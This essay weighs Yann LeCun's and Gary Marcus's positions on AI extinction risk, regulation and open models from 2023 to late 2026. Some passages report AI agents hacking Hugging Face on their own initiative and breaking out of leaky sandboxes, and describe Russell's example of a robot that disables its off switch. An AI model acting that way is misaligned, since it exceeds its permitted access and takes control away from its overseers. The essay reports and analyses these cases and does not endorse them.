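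Marcus had given the senators a more ordinary reason for doubt. In February Microsoft had released Sydney, the chatbot in its Bing search engine, and it advised a New York Times journalist to get a divorce. Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw it temporarily, as Meta had withdrawn Galactica, but Microsoft left it up. He called this a wake-up call and said it was why he had turned from technical questions to policy. Nobody died because of Sydney, but Microsoft had found an obvious problem in a product and kept it on the market because it was in a race with Google. LeCun's argument relied on companies behaving better than that when the stakes were higher. His fury at the critics when Meta withdrew Galactica also weakens his case.

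LeCun's last argument was that good AI would counter bad AI. If a criminal or a terrorist built a dangerous system, the people trying to stop them would have better ones. Byrnes replied that this works only if somebody has a powerful AI that reliably does what its owners want, which was the very point in dispute. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger against human criminals than against machines that nobody can control.

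### The audience vote

LeCun and Mitchell narrowly won the debate under the organisers' scoring, which rewards the side that gains support. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Von Wendt first saw figures of 61% to 39%, but a commenter on his post said the organisers later put the final result at 64% to 36%.

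Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That was the net change, so more people may have switched in each direction. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people sent an email, so a three-point shift could easily be noise. The audience had paid to attend and was not a random sample of the public. The safest conclusion is that about two-thirds of them thought AI was an existential threat both before and after they heard LeCun, even though 92% of the audience had said at the start that they were open to changing their minds.

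Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that Mitchell had helped LeCun by making him look moderate. Mitchell and LeCun argued the same side of the motion, but their reasons contradicted each other. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and that talking about extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming and would be docile, and that AI was about as likely as an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

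### Who gets to control AI

LeCun also resisted talk of extinction because he thought it would lead to bad laws. He wanted companies to release open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. By June he was saying that companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing because they wanted to crush open-source rivals and start-ups. Kahn noted that Meta, LeCun's employer, also had an obvious interest. Meta had released its LLaMA model only to selected researchers, but someone leaked it and it soon spread across the internet. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta to ask whether the company had been irresponsible. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, and let almost anyone use it commercially for free.

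On 29 October, days before a British government summit on AI safety, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of heavy lobbying aimed at regulatory capture, meaning rules that companies shape for their own benefit. He was replying to Tegmark, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition. If their campaign succeeded, LeCun wrote, a small number of companies would control AI. He considered that a catastrophe because he expected people to get most of their knowledge and culture through AI systems.

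Altman's Senate testimony partly supports this charge. He asked for licences, which a company with lawyers, auditors and a finished model can handle more easily than a newcomer can. But he also said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers. A threshold like that would exempt small laboratories but cover Meta, which may be part of why Meta's chief scientist disliked it. Profit also can't explain the warnings from Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, or Bengio, a university professor. And the danger might still be real even if every executive who talked about extinction was lobbying.

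Marcus also worried that regulation could protect large companies from competition. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Marcus answered "regulatory capture", describing rules that look impressive but only "keep out the little players". He told Senator Cory Booker that he was scared of a few companies shaping people's beliefs with data nobody else could inspect, a concern very close to the one LeCun wrote about in October.

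They drew opposite conclusions because they expected different things from government. LeCun assumed that companies would capture any body that licensed AI research, so he wanted to prevent a monopoly by giving the technology away. Marcus thought that without a regulator, the companies would govern themselves, and that "Trust us" was already their preferred plan. He wanted to include independent scientists in the process, give them access to models before release, and force companies to disclose their training data. Hawley thought agencies nearly always get captured, and wanted to let people sue AI companies instead. Marcus was willing to allow lawsuits as well as regulation, but said that a case can take ten years.

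LeCun's solution protects people from a monopoly, which Marcus's does not do by itself. But open release doesn't make a model more truthful, and Marcus had told the senators about an open-source chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a man's suicide. Their proposals conflict most directly over tracing. In June Marcus asked for licences and watermarks on all deployed generative AI, so that people could trace harm to whoever was responsible. Someone who has downloaded an open model can remove a watermark, and no company can recall the copy. LeCun's off switch has the same problem, because everyone who downloads a model controls the switch on their own copy, including anyone who wants to misuse it.

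Biological weapons are the hardest case for open models. LeCun dismissed this fear on social media and explained why at more length to Lex Fridman in March 2024. He said that an LLM doesn't help you make a bioweapon if you already have a search engine and a library, and that having a list of instructions is very different from being able to carry them out, because the laboratory work is difficult. Both points were reasonable about the models of 2023. They fit Marcus's own view of LLMs fairly well, and they count against the pathogen scenario he had described in March 2023. But they are claims about particular models, and a company can't take back an open model if its successor or a modified version turns out to be more useful to a terrorist than a library. That is a reason to check each model before releasing it, which is roughly what Marcus was asking for.

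LeCun's belief in defensive AI is more convincing for computer security than for biological viruses. Software defenders can use the same open models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. AI might also help defenders design a vaccine very quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it while the infection spread.

### Six months after the letter

The pause never happened, though Altman told the senators in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. The company at the centre of the letter was therefore doing roughly what the letter's sponsor had requested, but for its own reasons, and this made no noticeable difference. Google was training Gemini at the time and announced it in December, saying that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

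In September Tegmark told the Guardian that the letter had nevertheless had more impact than he expected. He pointed to the Senate hearings and the coming British summit as signs that politicians were now paying attention. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause but were stuck in a "race to the bottom", and none of them could stop alone. It is hard to know how much of this attention was due to the letter, since ChatGPT would have attracted plenty by itself. But Hawley did bring up the letter at the hearing, and Blumenthal put a memorandum from Tegmark's institute into the official record.

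In May, well before the six months were up, Cory Booker told Marcus that nobody was going to pause, and Marcus agreed that it wasn't realistic. He said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were, and to encourage more work on trustworthy AI instead of "a bigger version of something we already know to be unreliable". The problems did get attention, but the companies kept building bigger models.

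## How their positions held up, 2024 to December 2026

In late 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton accused AI sceptics, and Marcus above all, of offering people "phony comforts". Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that sceptics were hardly known for comforting anyone, and that they criticised people like LeCun for playing down the risks. He wrote that he would bet a lot that returns from LLMs were diminishing or soon would be, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing at once, because a global treaty tends to take a decade.

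This is a much better argument than his 2023 remark that the probability of disaster was "not 0%", because it takes time into account. If a treaty takes ten years and there is a one-in-twenty chance that dangerous AI arrives sooner, anyone who waits for proof before starting negotiations will be too late if that happens. The argument doesn't establish how much governments should give up for safety, but they would give up little by opening negotiations.

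### Marcus asks for another pause

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, a podcaster who calls himself an AI doomer, about p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) framed the question as whether p(doom) was about 50% or below 1%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (Robins, 2026) attributes the 50% figure to Shapira, so Marcus presumably defended the lower one.

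In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) wrote, "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." He thought people were too scattered, too genetically diverse and too resilient for machines to kill them all. That argument is reassuring about a war or a single epidemic, but less so about an opponent that could search for survivors. Even a low probability of extinction can mean many expected deaths. For example, a 0.5% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths.

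Marcus published this on 9 September 2026, during a public panic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a post saying that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that researchers routinely estimate the odds of this. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10% within a decade. Marcus suspected that some of this talk was marketing. But he thought there was a real danger of catastrophe from engineered pathogens, wars started or worsened by disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure, and he saw no serious plan for dealing with it.

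He therefore called for a public boycott, and for companies to stop building "(or at least deploying)" what he called incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He did not want a permanent ban. He also endorsed a proposal on existential risk, provided the word "existential" was changed to "catastrophic".

Marcus's view of politics had changed the most since 2023. He wrote that the senators he testified to had seemed eager to act, but that nothing substantial had reached a vote and he had lost faith in the government. He later told television audiences that self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026) and that AI would lead to deaths (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

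### LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun's view of extinction risk barely changed. In March 2024 he told Lex Fridman that stories of AI escaping and killing everyone rested on mostly false assumptions, starting with the idea that superintelligence would arrive as a single event. In October 2026 he said he wasn't worried "at all" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The two men now nearly agreed about the chance of extinction, which Marcus put at under 1% and LeCun at roughly zero, but they still disagreed about almost everything that followed from it.

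LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he objected that Meta had pulled his research group into short-term work on its language models, and there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He founded AMI Labs to build world models, and the company raised €1 billion in one day, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

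The move is some evidence of sincerity. In 2023 critics could say that LeCun defended open models because Meta was giving them away. By 2026 Meta had mostly stopped, and he was still defending them, partly through Project Tapestry, a scheme in which countries would train a shared model together without handing over their data. (He does have a new interest, since investors have paid him to show that LLMs are the wrong approach.)

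In a November 2025 essay, Marcus argued that LeCun had been hostile to criticism of LLMs for years and fully changed his mind only after Galactica failed and ChatGPT succeeded. The timing gives this account some support, but LeCun had published his world-model paper five months before Galactica. Marcus added in a footnote that LeCun had consistently minimised the harm his work did, which is closer to their real disagreement.

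They clashed again in May 2026, when LeCun predicted that researchers would have a general method for training world models within a year to eighteen months. Marcus (2026) replied on X that LeCun had finally said something Marcus hadn't been saying for years, but "too bad it's wrong, and he is back on the hype train". They were arguing about capability, but the prediction also matters for safety. LeCun has a billion euros and expects the method soon, so he can no longer say that it is too early to work on safety. AMI Labs has said that its systems will plan their actions "while taking safety guidelines into account". That is the right aim, but stating it doesn't answer Byrnes's worry about how to give such a machine the right goals.

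LeCun spent much of 2026 attacking people who warned about AI. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that in May he called their predictions of mass unemployment and extinction "extremely destructive" because some teenagers believed them and became depressed. That harm would not show that the predictions were wrong. He also said executives had a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. By October he was calling talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. His claims about executives' motives and bad marketing could both be true, since in May he was talking mostly about jobs, but the October remark makes it harder to explain the extinction warnings as salesmanship.

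In June the United States was blocking foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. LeCun compared this to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He was defending access to Anthropic's models, though at the same trade fair he accused the company of lobbying to make open source illegal. In 2023 LeCun had supported regulating products, and a rule about who may use a finished model regulates a product. But he told a United Nations audience that limiting access to AI for security reasons was like "medieval obscurantism", in a speech transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). That objection goes beyond calling this particular rule unfair to foreigners or ineffective, and it would leave regulators very little to regulate.

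### The off-ramp and the Riemann hypothesis

Both men had called LLMs an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI. In October 2023, *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discussed MathGLM, a language model that still got multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. Marcus concluded that LLMs didn't truly understand multiplication, no matter how much data they were trained on.

Three years later LLMs were proving famous theorems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime, called the results extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). In October OpenAI released 372 papers, which Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected to lead to all sorts of new work once people understood them. On 20 November the mathematician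 Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof within days.

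Marcus called this "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that, as far as Marcus could tell, AI could not have done it alone. Human guidance is a less convincing explanation for 372 papers at once. Marcus (2026) had been more open-minded about those papers in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, where he wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI or a clever method that works only where a computer can check the answer. He complained, with good reason, that nobody outside OpenAI could tell which, because the company had disclosed neither the architecture nor the failure rate.

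LeCun had given the same explanation beforehand. He told his UN audience that LLMs were smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics, where they could "invent new things a little bit" because a machine can verify a program or a theorem. By the end of the year, "a little bit" had turned out to be an understatement, and his remark at the Paris trade fair that LLMs spread knowledge and don't generate it had turned out to be wrong.

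The explanation is still a good one, because a system that makes frequent mistakes can still produce a perfect proof if a reliable checker rejects the mistakes. This lets both men keep a version of the off-ramp claim. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that systems which generate many candidates and use a second component to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Marcus can point to Lean as the kind of symbolic software he wanted to pair with neural networks.

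This is a much smaller claim than the one people heard in 2023, when LeCun told the Toronto audience that developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years. Three years later he was complaining that every laboratory was chasing the same LLM benchmarks. The laboratories had found that they could keep making progress by adding other components to LLMs. Marcus's position held up somewhat better, because he had expected LLMs to survive as one tool among many. His bet on diminishing returns also looks bad, though he had advised everyone to hedge it.

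Whether the current approach will lead to human-level AI is still open. Gowers noted in August that LLMs were not better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, and LeCun often points out that machines can pass the bar exam but nobody has a domestic robot. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky responded to the proof by saying the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. LeCun says that self-improvement hardly applies outside coding and mathematics. That is less comforting than he makes it sound, because much AI research is coding, and so is breaking into computers, where an attacker quickly learns whether an attempt has worked.

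### Hackers and leaky sandboxes

Marcus had warned in 2023 that criminals would put LLMs to use. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models, or access to other companies' models that somebody had resold illegally. This is close to what Marcus predicted. (His most immediate prediction, that AI fakes would make the 2024 American election a train wreck, did much less well. Meta, hardly a neutral party, said that AI content made up under 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's big elections.)

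The same report also supports LeCun's position fairly well. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. LeCun had compared such fears to spam and email scams, which he said people had fixed. That overstates it, but email is still usable. However, many organisations don't follow good security practice, and faster, cheaper attacks will reach more of them.

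A week later the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research during the attack. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

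The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore provides little evidence about LeCun's belief that good AI will beat bad AI, because there was no good AI on the other side. It does show that he was wrong to dismiss the danger. The result is also hard to reconcile with Marcus's idea of mediocre AI risk. He still says the problem is unreliability and not machines that are "too smart", but these models were dangerous because they were good at the task.

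In July of that year, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, but sandbox testing was one of his own reasons in 2023 for not worrying. That argument assumed competent engineers, and he now says that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. Russell had also warned him, using the example of a coffee robot, about machines that do what they were told in ways their makers never considered. LeCun told Manyika that people will remain the boss of AI systems cleverer than they are, much as a professor directs doctoral students. That comparison doesn't account for AI systems that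 break in where they aren't allowed, a problem professors rarely have with their students.

Marcus concluded instead that developers should either make LLMs reliable or start again with determinism as the goal, so that the same input always gives the same output. He wrote that search engines and route planners, which follow fixed rules, had never broken out of a sandbox. Determinism would make AI easier to test. But search engines are safe partly because they can't do very much, and Russell's robot disables its off switch every time even though it is deterministic.

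### Laboratory skill

Researchers have since tested LeCun's claim that laboratory work is the hard part of making a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is good evidence for LeCun, and better than anything either man had in 2023, but it has limits. A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest effect. Novices are also not the only concern, since someone with training might lack only one piece of knowledge. Finally, the trial tested models from mid-2025. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons (*System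 Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). In November it judged that its newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel ones.

LeCun would say that Anthropic is deluded about its own products. Anthropic's decision to treat a model as dangerous doesn't measure what novices can do with it, but someone could test that without trusting Anthropic by repeating the trial with current models. Progress in biology may be slower than in mathematics or hacking, because checking an answer means growing something and waiting.

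### OpenAI asks for limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The plan has much in common with the letter that Altman's company had ignored three and a half years earlier.

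In 2023 Marcus had asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. OpenAI now suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected within days that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also miss most of what bothers Marcus, because a model can predict text very well and still be untrustworthy. An agreement among companies is also still self-regulation, which Marcus had repeatedly called inadequate that autumn. Given his stated views, he should welcome the safeguards and want a government to enforce them.

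LeCun's stated views, by contrast, suggest he would oppose a limit that the leading companies write for themselves, probably because he would see it as regulatory capture. But if he is right that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence, the limit should hardly restrict anyone, at least until his company, AMI Labs, succeeds with a different approach.
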